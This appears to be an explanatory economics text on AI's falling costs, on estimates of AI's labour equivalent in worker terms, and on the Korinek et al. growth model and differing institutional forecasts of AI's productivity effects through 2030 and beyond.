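The price of a given result from AI has fallen much faster than the price of chips. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman published an estimate of how the cost of reaching fixed levels of performance has changed on five benchmarks, which are standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. This is about a 13-fold fall per year. Electricity, batteries, DNA sequencing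 and computing itself never became cheaper that quickly.

Other estimates vary widely.

| Source | Yearly fall in price | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | 9- to 900-fold | six benchmarks, price per unit of text |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | fixed benchmark scores |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | five benchmarks, average |

The very wide range in the earlier study by Epoch AI comes partly from measuring the price per unit of text. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each unit of text is cheap. The results also depend on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold a year on a harder one.

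Under Genewein and colleagues' conservative assumptions, better chips and software explain about a 4.5-fold fall in prices (1.5 × 3). Prices have fallen faster than that, which they attribute partly to price competition and more efficient ways of serving customers. Competition can reduce profit margins only so far, so that part of the decline may not continue. Test scores may also exaggerate the trend, since developers can train small, cheap models to do well on familiar kinds of question without making them equally good at real work.

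AI users' bills do not necessarily shrink when prices fall 13-fold a year, because that fall applies to an ability that already exists, and many customers move to the newest model as soon as it appears. The main economic effect is on tasks that AI can already do but that were too expensive. At this rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about 50 cents in three years.

### From chips to digital workers

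Modelling AI and growth usually requires expressing compute as labour. In October 2025 Epoch AI published a rough conversion for OpenAI's compute, based on tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes).

The calculation begins with how many tokens OpenAI's chips produce each day. The company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day at realistic efficiency. Its model at the time, GPT-5, needed an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage data give a similar estimate of 20 trillion, based on 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion tokens a day.

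The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same work. In tests by the research organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

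The comparison with the brain's assumed 10^15 operations per second skips tokens altogether. A brain would perform 8.6 × 10^19 operations in a day, so OpenAI's 10^25 daily operations match only about 115,000 brains. That is roughly 60 times lower than the median and 700 times lower than the estimate from thinking speed. (Epoch AI itself gives the gap as 500-fold.)

Producing 19 trillion tokens from 10^25 operations takes about 500 billion operations per token, so a model needs about 1.3 × 10^17 operations to produce a person's 240,000 daily tokens. The brain supposedly uses 700 times as many in a day, which explains the gap between the two estimates. The brain comparison assumes that models and brains are equally efficient, whereas the token method uses what existing models actually need. A brain also sees, moves a body and keeps it alive, none of which goes into writing a report. For tasks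 that models can already do, the token method is the better guide, particularly the version based on completed tasks. The brain comparison is most useful for guessing at the needs of future systems that could do everything a person does, though its figure of 10^15 operations per second is very uncertain.

In October 2026 Li and Bye made a much larger estimate, which covered all the world's new chips instead of one company's. They converted projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 into a number of chips, then multiplied by how many agents each chip can run at once. They found that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, compared with 40 for an employee, so they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek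 V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, equal in hours to 8 billion workers.

| Estimate | Chips included | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain comparison, 2025 | OpenAI's, for running models | about 115,000 |
| Completed software tasks, 2025 | the same | 2.4–24 million |
| Thinking speed, 2025 | the same | 80 million |
| Most capable models, 2026 | all shipped 2025–2027 | 140–700 million |
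| Cheaper open model, 2026 | the same | 8 billion |

The estimates rise from 7 million to hundreds of millions mostly because they cover different things. The 2025 median works out to about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. The stock will probably be between 100 and 140 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, so the later estimate for the most capable models implies only one to seven workers per H100-equivalent.

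The two estimates also differ in what they measure. The 2025 method is meant to measure work done, while Li and Bye count hours, even though an agent may finish a person's day of work in ten minutes or run all night without producing anything useful. Li and Bye also assume that every chip runs agents. If only 20 percent of the compute served paying customers, as they assume when estimating revenue, their estimate would fall from 140–700 million workers to 28–140 million.

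None of these numbers can be added directly to a growth model as extra workers. They apply only to tasks that AI can do, and weak links would still limit what 700 million additional programmers could produce, as they did for the planners in the house-building example.

Li and Bye are unsure whether anyone will buy so much work. At current prices, agents running on 20 percent of the compute would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices are also likely to fall. After another 13-fold drop, the same hours of work would sell for $200 to $400 billion, and developers would have to sell 13 times as many hours to earn as much as they would at current prices.

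## How do automation and capital deepening raise output per person?

AI can raise output per person by making tasks cheaper, which raises total factor productivity (TFP), and by leading firms to invest in more capital per worker. Korinek and colleagues model both effects in the US economy. In their middle scenario, "substantial change", AI raises TFP by only about 3 percent by the start of 2030, but GDP ends up 8.3 percent above the path it would follow without AI. Extra capital makes up most of the difference.

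The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published the model in September 2026. Its equations are standard and public, so anyone can recompute the results. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The assumptions about AI in 2030 are the weaker part, and nobody can check them yet. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

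### From cheaper tasks to higher productivity

The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as one contract review. Four numbers describe what AI does. In the substantial scenario they have these values at the start of 2030:

- AI can do or help with 30 percent of the work that people did before AI, weighted by wages (*m* = 0.30). All of it is in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of US workers.
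- People use AI for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks (*d* = 0.40), so AI takes part in 12 percent of all work.
- AI makes each of these instances 57 percent more productive, which cuts its cost by 36 percent (*a* = 0.45, the natural logarithm of 1.57).
- AI does 75 percent of these instances outright and assists a worker with the rest (*ψ* = 0.75).

Economists convert such savings into a figure for the whole economy with Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of total spending. If bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. For AI the calculation is:

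TFP gain ≈ labour share × tasks affected × instances with AI × gain per instance

0.032 ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45

The calculation includes the labour share because the 30 percent refers to work that people do, and labour accounts for only 60 percent of total costs. A small change in the logarithm of TFP is close to a percentage change, so the result is a TFP gain of a little over 3 percent. The calculation omits the automation share because a given saving adds the same amount to TFP whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

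Hulten's theorem holds for any efficient economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output, but it is accurate only for small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper and is a poor substitute for other tasks, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further savings on that task raise output by less. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, the exact gain is 0.029, compared with the theorem's estimate of 0.032.

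The error from using Hulten's theorem grows quickly with the size of the productivity gain. The value of 0.45 is close to results from field trials and leading firms, but an estimate from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude is 1.6, which would make workers about five times as productive. With 1.6 instead of 0.45, Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of 0.115, while the exact solution gives 0.081. The exact gain is smaller because the remaining work limits output, so making the AI tasks still cheaper adds little.

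### Why output rises more than productivity

To get from productivity to output per worker, the model needs two more numbers. The reinstatement ratio (*ρ*) is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates. In the substantial scenario it is 0.25, or one new task for every four automated ones. That is less than in recent history, since one study found a ratio of about one half for 1987 to 2017. The rental price of capital (*r*) is what it costs to use a machine or building for a year. With *σ* for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and *s*K and *s*L for the capital and labour shares, the approximate gain in output per worker is:

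Δln(Y/L) ≈ *mda* + (1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* − (1 − *σ*)*ψmda* − *σ*(*s*K/*s*L)Δln *r*

For the substantial scenario, the parts of this equation work out as follows.

| Effect on output per worker | Calculation | Size (log change × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks become cheaper, and capital grows with output | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 | +5.40 |
| Work moves from people to machines | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12 | +6.75 |
| Cheaper automated tasks take a smaller share of spending | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.12 × 0.45 | −2.02 |
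| Capital becomes more expensive | 0.5 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.045 | −1.50 |
| Total | | +8.63 |

Cheaper tasks raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 3.2 percent. They raise output by more, 5.4 percent, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital, as it does without AI.

Moving work to machines has the largest effect. AI does 9 percent of people's former work outright (75 percent of 12 percent), and new tasks for people replace a quarter of that, so the range of work left for people shrinks by 6.75 percent. The same number of workers can then put about 7 percent more labour into each remaining task. If the capital stock grows in proportion, total output also rises by about 7 percent.

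Limited substitution between tasks reduces the gain, as does scarce capital. Automated tasks such as contract review become cheaper, but doing more of them is a poor substitute for other work, so the economy spends a smaller share of its income on them and needs less capital to do them. Demand for machines also rises across the economy at once, which raises the rental price of capital by about 4.5 percent and discourages some investment.

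The total of 8.63 corresponds to a gain of about 9 percent. GDP rises less in the full model, by 8.3 percent, mainly because some people who lost cognitive jobs have not yet found other work. Unemployment in 2030 is 4.6 percent instead of the normal 3.8 percent.

In growth accounting terms, capital deepening accounts for about two-thirds of the total output gain from AI by 2030. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger by then than it would be without AI. With a capital share that averages about 42 percent over the period, the extra capital adds about 5.4 percent to output. Total factor productivity adds about 3 percent, and lower employment subtracts half a percent.

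The economy needs so much capital because of automation. If AI only assisted workers, with the same savings on the same tasks, the equation would give a gain of about 5 percent instead of 9.

Output can also rise substantially when AI saves little. If AI made each instance only about 10 percent more productive instead of 57 percent, TFP would rise by 0.7 percent, but the equation would still give a 6 percent gain in output per worker, almost all of it from additional machines. The country has to pay for those machines by consuming less or borrowing from abroad, and their owners expect a return. A rise in GDP can therefore overstate how much better off AI makes the country. The TFP gain is a better guide to how much more the country can produce from the same resources.

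### When capital arrives slowly

In the substantial scenario, firms would want about 18 percent more capital if AI did not raise its price. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital grows 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price, which is an elasticity of capital supply of 3. They also report results for other elasticities.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Extra capital, substantial scenario | Extra GDP, substantial scenario | Extra GDP, extreme scenario |
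|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 3 (main assumption) | 13.8% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| 6 | 15.7% | 9.1% | 37.2% |
| No limit | 18.2% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

If no extra capital were added, the first-order equation would give a gain of about 3 percent in the substantial scenario, equal to the TFP gain. The supply of capital can therefore change the result by a factor of three, even under the same assumptions about what AI can do and how widely people use it.

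The main assumption, an elasticity of 3, is fairly optimistic. It is half of a long-run estimate by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, but the economy in their model takes decades to adjust fully. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would imply an elasticity lower than 3. They chose the higher number because much of the capital that automates cognitive work is computing equipment, which companies can finance globally and build in a year or two.

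The required investment is very large. Without AI, US GDP would be about $33.5 trillion in 2030 at 2025 prices, and the capital stock would be worth about 3.5 times that. Increasing the capital stock by 13.8 percent would therefore take about $16 trillion. If world spending on AI chips and data centres grew by 70 percent a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it would total only about $10 trillion between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. The extreme scenario requires about $66 trillion of extra capital in the United States alone. Building it in three and a half years would take about half of GDP each year, on top of normal investment.

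These totals probably overstate what AI would need. The model assumes that all capital loses 5 percent of its value a year, which is typical of a mix of buildings and machines. Chips lose value much faster, so a dollar invested in them has to deliver its services sooner, and a given amount of automated work needs a smaller stock. But the model does not track saving, so it doesn't show whether the country could afford the investment. This makes the 32.4 percent gain in the extreme scenario especially doubtful. The 21.3 percent gain at an elasticity of 1 seems safer, even for someone who accepts every assumption about AI.

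### Three scenarios for 2030

The three scenarios make different assumptions about AI, but the supply of capital responds in the same way in all of them.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
| Share of work that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of instances with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work involving AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
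| Productivity gain per instance | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP growth per member of the labour force | 1.7% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
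| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Net return to capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Growth per member of the labour force is GDP growth minus 0.33 percentage points, the rate at which the labour force grows in the model. AI does not add to the population, so the three GDP gains are also gains in GDP per capita.

Labour productivity rises more than output per person because fewer people have jobs. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, and output per employed worker is about 45 percent higher than without AI, compared with 32 percent for output per person. Slow adjustment in the labour market reduces output. If wages in cognitive jobs fell fast enough to keep almost everyone employed, GDP would be 36.6 percent above the no-AI path.

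The labour share falls because the whole wage bill for an automated task moves to the owners of machines, even when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. In the substantial scenario, it drops by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, GDP per capita is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but the labour share is only 45 percent. Workers as a group therefore earn almost the same as they would have without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and virtually all of the gain goes to owners of capital.

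Most of the growth comes near the end of the period. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios in mid-2026, with AI able to affect 14 percent of work and people using it for 10 percent of that work, so it takes part in 1.4 percent of all work. Capability and use then follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off near their limits. The scenarios barely diverge until after 2027. By 2030, AI's share of work grows threefold in the modest scenario, about ninefold in the substantial one and about 21-fold in the extreme one.

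The starting values are uncertain. The 14 percent comes from a measure of which work tasks people use Claude for. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, argue that such measures are likely to be inaccurate because software that sorts conversations usually cannot tell what job the user has. For example, it classifies more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. When a lawyer edits a contract, the software may count it as editing, although the lawyer's task is drafting a legal document.

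Bick and colleagues instead asked a national sample of workers which of their tasks they use generative AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations, but for most tasks fewer than half of the workers who do them use it. Workers who use AI for a task may still use it only occasionally. This supports starting with a low share of instances, and the 10 percent is well below the 18 percent of US firms that reported using AI in late 2025.

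Errors in the starting values have little effect on the 2030 results, because the values for 2030 are separate assumptions. These errors matter more for judging which scenario is realistic. If AI were already used in 3 percent of work, that share would have to rise fourfold instead of ninefold to reach the substantial scenario.

### What US adults expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time AI would save, how much AI would do alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in another occupation.

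The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030. In the model's terms, AI could then affect 44 percent of all work, nearly as much as in the extreme scenario. The median answers also imply that people will use AI for 40 percent of what it can do, that it will cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and that about half of its use will be automation.

The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question for 2030. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Running the model once with the median answer to each question gives a GDP gain of about 10 percent, the figure that Anthropic reports for the typical respondent. The middle half of respondents gave answers that imply GDP gains between 3 and 19 percent, and about 10 percent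 of respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario.

This is not a public forecast of GDP, because the survey had no questions about GDP. For assumptions the survey did not cover, including the supply of capital and the number of new tasks, the researchers used the substantial scenario's values, which brings the results closer to that scenario.

The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When asked about their own jobs, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27 percent of working hours. Answers about the list of eight tasks imply 71 percent. With 27 percent and the other median answers unchanged, the equation gives a GDP gain of about 4 percent instead of 10. The lower number may be more reliable because people know their own work better than they know science or software development, but they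 may also find it hard to imagine a machine doing their job.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the median staff answers imply GDP growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the public.

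Beliefs about time savings contribute most to that gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic staff say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults. Staff use the newest models every day, so their answers may show what others will experience later. But many of them write software, which AI does unusually well, and all work for a company that depends on AI's success.

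### What the model leaves out

The model covers only cognitive work and assumes no advances in robotics. AI therefore makes the 38 percent of workers in other occupations more productive only by giving them more capital and slightly better general technology. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because capable robots would raise growth, and leaving them out becomes harder to justify the further ahead they forecast.

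The model also does not separate computing equipment from other capital. A forecast of chip production therefore affects its results only if someone also changes the assumptions about AI's abilities or use. Because the model treats all capital as equally scarce, it cannot show how a shortage of chips could hold back automation while ordinary machines and buildings remained plentiful.

The model also leaves out improvements in how well machines do the tasks they already did before 2024, which probably makes its growth estimates too low. It has no recessions, financial crises or fall in spending when large numbers of people lose their jobs, which probably makes its estimates too high in the extreme scenario. It also omits the spending boom from building data centres, so GDP could grow faster in the next few years than the model predicts, even if AI itself disappoints.

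According to Anthropic, some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP on top of its normal trend, so AI helps research mainly by making the economy larger. Discoveries do not improve AI itself. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a likely lower bound.

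## Why do ten-year estimates of AI's effect differ so much?

Korinek and colleagues estimate productivity gains by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by how much AI saves on that work. Most ten-year forecasts use a version of this method, which Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". Yet the forecasts they cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. After ten years, the lower figure would make an economy about 1 percent richer and the higher one about 40 percent. Because the method is mostly multiplication, the inputs that cause the gap are easy to identify.

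### One formula, two answers

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024. It applies Hulten's theorem with four inputs:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share of GDP × share profitable to automate × labour cost saving × labour share

0.0066 = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535

A task is "exposed" if AI could do it or make it much faster. Researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania judged in 2023 that about 20 percent of US work was exposed. A study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues found that, at current costs, the technology would pay for itself in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Multiplying these two shares gives an estimate that AI changes 4.6 percent of the economy in ten years.

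The 27 percent saving in labour costs is the average of two studies' results. One found a 40 percent productivity gain for analysts using ChatGPT, and the other a 14 percent gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of exposed work, so saving 27 percent of labour costs cuts the total cost of that work by about 14 percent. A saving of that size on 4.6 percent of the economy raises TFP by 0.66 percent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year.

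An early version of the paper estimated 0.71 percent. Readers could easily take this for an annual rate, so Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that it was the total for ten years.

Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) used the same formula and got 0.68 points a year, ten times as much. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator updated in November 2026, lists both sets of inputs. The table starts from Acemoglu's result and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time.

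| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 4.3% | 0.43 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% | 0.64 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% | 0.68 |

Exposure makes the largest difference to the estimates, and the higher exposure figure is weakly supported. That figure comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities a job requires instead of rating the job's tasks. A job may require abilities that AI has and still consist mostly of tasks that AI can't do. The study also measured the exposed share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar. Another study they cite, which did rate tasks, found exposure of 18.5 percent for advanced countries.

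They have a stronger case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent depends on AI getting no cheaper for ten years. In Svanberg and colleagues' projections, the share rises to about 50 percent if costs fall by 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halve each year.

To estimate the saving per task, Aghion and Bunel include a study in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested a very narrow task. They also use the gain of about 25 percent that the customer service staff reached after a few months, instead of the 14 percent from the first month. They took their labour share of 57 percent from an early version of Acemoglu's paper, so the difference there is not a real disagreement.

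Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year when they set every input to the lowest value they consider plausible, and 1.24 when they set every input to the highest. They also compare AI with earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. In both cases it later fell below its earlier rate. These figures show what a major technology can do, but using them to forecast AI's effect assumes that AI will be equally important, which is what needs to be estimated.

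The Stone Center also includes three scenarios for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues. Averaged over six years, the scenarios imply TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. Even the modest scenario reaches by 2030 the total gain that Acemoglu estimates for ten years.

### The institutional estimates on a common scale

Banks, governments and international organisations have published their own estimates, but they measure different things. Some report TFP, others labour productivity or GDP.

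Goldman Sachs economists wrote in 2023 that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year over ten years (quoted in Cunningham 2025). The ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI, so this is not a forecast for 2023 to 2033.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has revised its estimates several times. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) starts from task-level savings, as Acemoglu does, but estimates exposure and adoption separately for each industry. It then traces how savings in one industry make supplies cheaper for others, and estimates that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to TFP growth a year. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) puts the US range at 0.3 to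 0.7 points, with gains up to 50 percent smaller in other G7 countries. A later version of *Miracle or Myth?*, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, gives 0.3 to 0.9 points.

The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) puts AI's contribution to annual labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the most exposed countries. According to Conversable Economist, an OECD report from April 2026 puts the gain at 0.2 to 0.4 points if firms adopt AI slowly, and at up to 1.3 points if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and also becomes more capable. For comparison, labour productivity in the G7 grew by 0.6 percent a year between 2014 and 2023. In its December 2026 outlook, the OECD expects 0.2 to 0.6 points of extra productivity growth if people use AI more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global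 economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

US forecasters are more cautious. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Cunningham's summary puts the exposed share of labour income at 40 percent and the gain at 0.15 percentage points a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, expects US output to be 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would be without AI, according to Fortune (2026). AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts this gain at 0.1 percentage points a year.

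The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in January 2026 that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, according to *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

The last column of the table converts these estimates to labour productivity growth. Capital deepening makes labour productivity rise by more than TFP. In *Miracle or Myth?* it rises about 1.6 times as much, and the table applies that ratio to the other TFP estimates. GDP figures need no conversion if AI does not change the number of people working.

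| Estimate | Economy | Period | Published measure | Points a year | As labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US | ten years after wide adoption | labour productivity | just under 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Acemoglu, 2024–25 | US | ten years | TFP | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | advanced economies | ten years | TFP | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| OECD, 2024 | US | ten years | TFP | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
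| OECD, 2025 | most exposed G7 countries | ten years | labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | US | about ten years | TFP | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| IMF, January 2026 | world | medium term | GDP | 0.1–0.8 | 0.1–0.8 |
| CBO, February 2026 | US | 2026–2036 | GDP | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| OECD, April 2026 | G7 | ten years | labour productivity | 0.2–1.3 | 0.2–1.3 |
| OECD, December 2026 | not specified | not specified | productivity | 0.2–0.6 | 0.2–0.6 |

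The conversion from TFP to GDP is rough. For Acemoglu's estimate, it gives a GDP gain of a little over 1 percent in ten years, at the bottom of the 1.1 to 1.6 percent range reported in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. But the ratio of GDP gains to TFP gains depends on how much firms invest. In one global scenario from BNP Paribas, TFP rises by 2.4 percent and GDP by 4 percent, while in another, GDP rises by less than TFP.

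Confusing TFP with labour productivity can change the result of a comparison. The top of the OECD's 2024 range for TFP is 0.6 points, and the top of its December 2026 range is also 0.6. If the newer figure refers to TFP, the estimate has hardly changed, but if it refers to labour productivity, it is a third lower than the 0.9 points the OECD gave for that measure in 2024.

On the common scale, most of the institutional estimates fall between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points a year. Adding the top of that range to 2 percent growth in US output per person would give 3.3 percent. None of these forecasts comes close to double-digit growth.

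### Newer evidence on savings and adoption

Acemoglu's calculation and Aghion and Bunel's both take their task savings from studies published in 2023, which tested models from that year or earlier. The 20 percent exposure figure is just as old. AI has improved greatly since then, so each input needs checking against later evidence.

Estimates of time savings have risen most. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's calculation with one based on Anthropic's data about how people use its models. In both, the work AI affects accounts for 18 to 20 percent of total wages. Experiments show people working 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, but the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times as fast. Adhikari gets 0.06 percentage points of extra growth a year from the experiments and 0.7 to 1.2 from the usage data.

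The usage figures probably overstate the typical time saving, because people bring AI the tasks it does well and the time they would have needed without it is an estimate. A tenfold speedup also saves at most 90 percent of the labour cost, so it adds less to output than it may seem. With Acemoglu's other inputs, a 90 percent saving would add about 0.2 percentage points a year if people kept buying the same mix of goods and services. It would add nearly 0.6 if they bought so much more of the cheaper work that its share of spending stayed constant (an elasticity of substitution of one). Both results are below 0.7, so faster work alone can't account for the higher estimates.

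The price of AI has also fallen faster than Aghion and Bunel assumed. At the rate of chip improvement that Epoch AI reports, the cost of a calculation falls by a third each year. At that rate, Svanberg and colleagues' projections put the profitable share between 50 and 80 percent after ten years. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster still, but computing is only part of the cost of adoption. A hospital that automates its records also has to pay to connect its systems, retrain staff and check the results.

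A task can be profitable to automate long before anyone automates it. According to Xinhua, the OECD's December outlook found that less than 10 percent of individuals use AI every day and that most firms with AI have not reorganised their work around it. In surveys by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, described by Conversable Economist, American workers are more likely than Europeans to use generative AI and spend more of their working time with it. Firms with better personnel management use it more, which suggests that adoption depends on more than buying the software.

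A cautious update would keep exposure at 20 percent, raise the profitable share to 50 percent, and use a saving of 0.45, as in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues. With Acemoglu's labour share, the formula then gives a TFP gain of 0.24 points a year, or about 0.4 points of labour productivity. That is more than three times Acemoglu's result, even though it assumes AI affects no more kinds of work than researchers expected in 2023. With Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent exposure, the TFP gain would triple to 0.72 points a year. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the economy's work AI will be able to do.

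### The defence of low estimates

Acemoglu argues that the early experiments tested AI on unusually suitable work. Tasks such as calculating a tax bill are easy to learn because they have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In harder tasks, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough, the right decision depends on context, and people may not know for a long time whether it was correct. AI has less to learn from in these tasks, so Acemoglu expects smaller savings and lowers his estimate of the ten-year TFP gain from 0.71 percent to less than 0.55 percent.

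Adjusting for the difference between easy and hard tasks removes only about a quarter of the gain. The difference matters more as a reason to expect the share of work AI affects to stay near 20 percent, because hard tasks make up much of health care, education and management.

Slow adoption is a better-supported reason for caution over ten years. Aghion and Bunel, despite their higher estimate, describe how factories first used electricity to turn the same central shaft that water or steam had driven. Productivity rose only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, when small motors let owners rearrange their machines. If firms take as long to reorganise around AI, most of the benefit will come after the ten years covered by the forecasts. Aghion and Bunel also warn that a few large companies control data and computing power and could keep out new competitors, as they believe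 happened after the computer boom.

Acemoglu also points to harmful uses, such as algorithms designed to manipulate people online. These can earn money and so raise GDP while making people worse off. This is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of welfare, but it does not make a low GDP forecast more likely to be right.

### The range of tasks as an assumption

Critics reply that the formula gives a small estimate because its inputs cap the result. Even if AI did every exposed task for free, the formula would give a TFP gain of only about 11 percent over ten years, or 1 percentage point a year, with Acemoglu's values for exposure and labour share. With Aghion and Bunel's values, the limit is 34 percent. However much AI improves, the formula can't give a larger gain unless the forecaster raises the share of exposed tasks.

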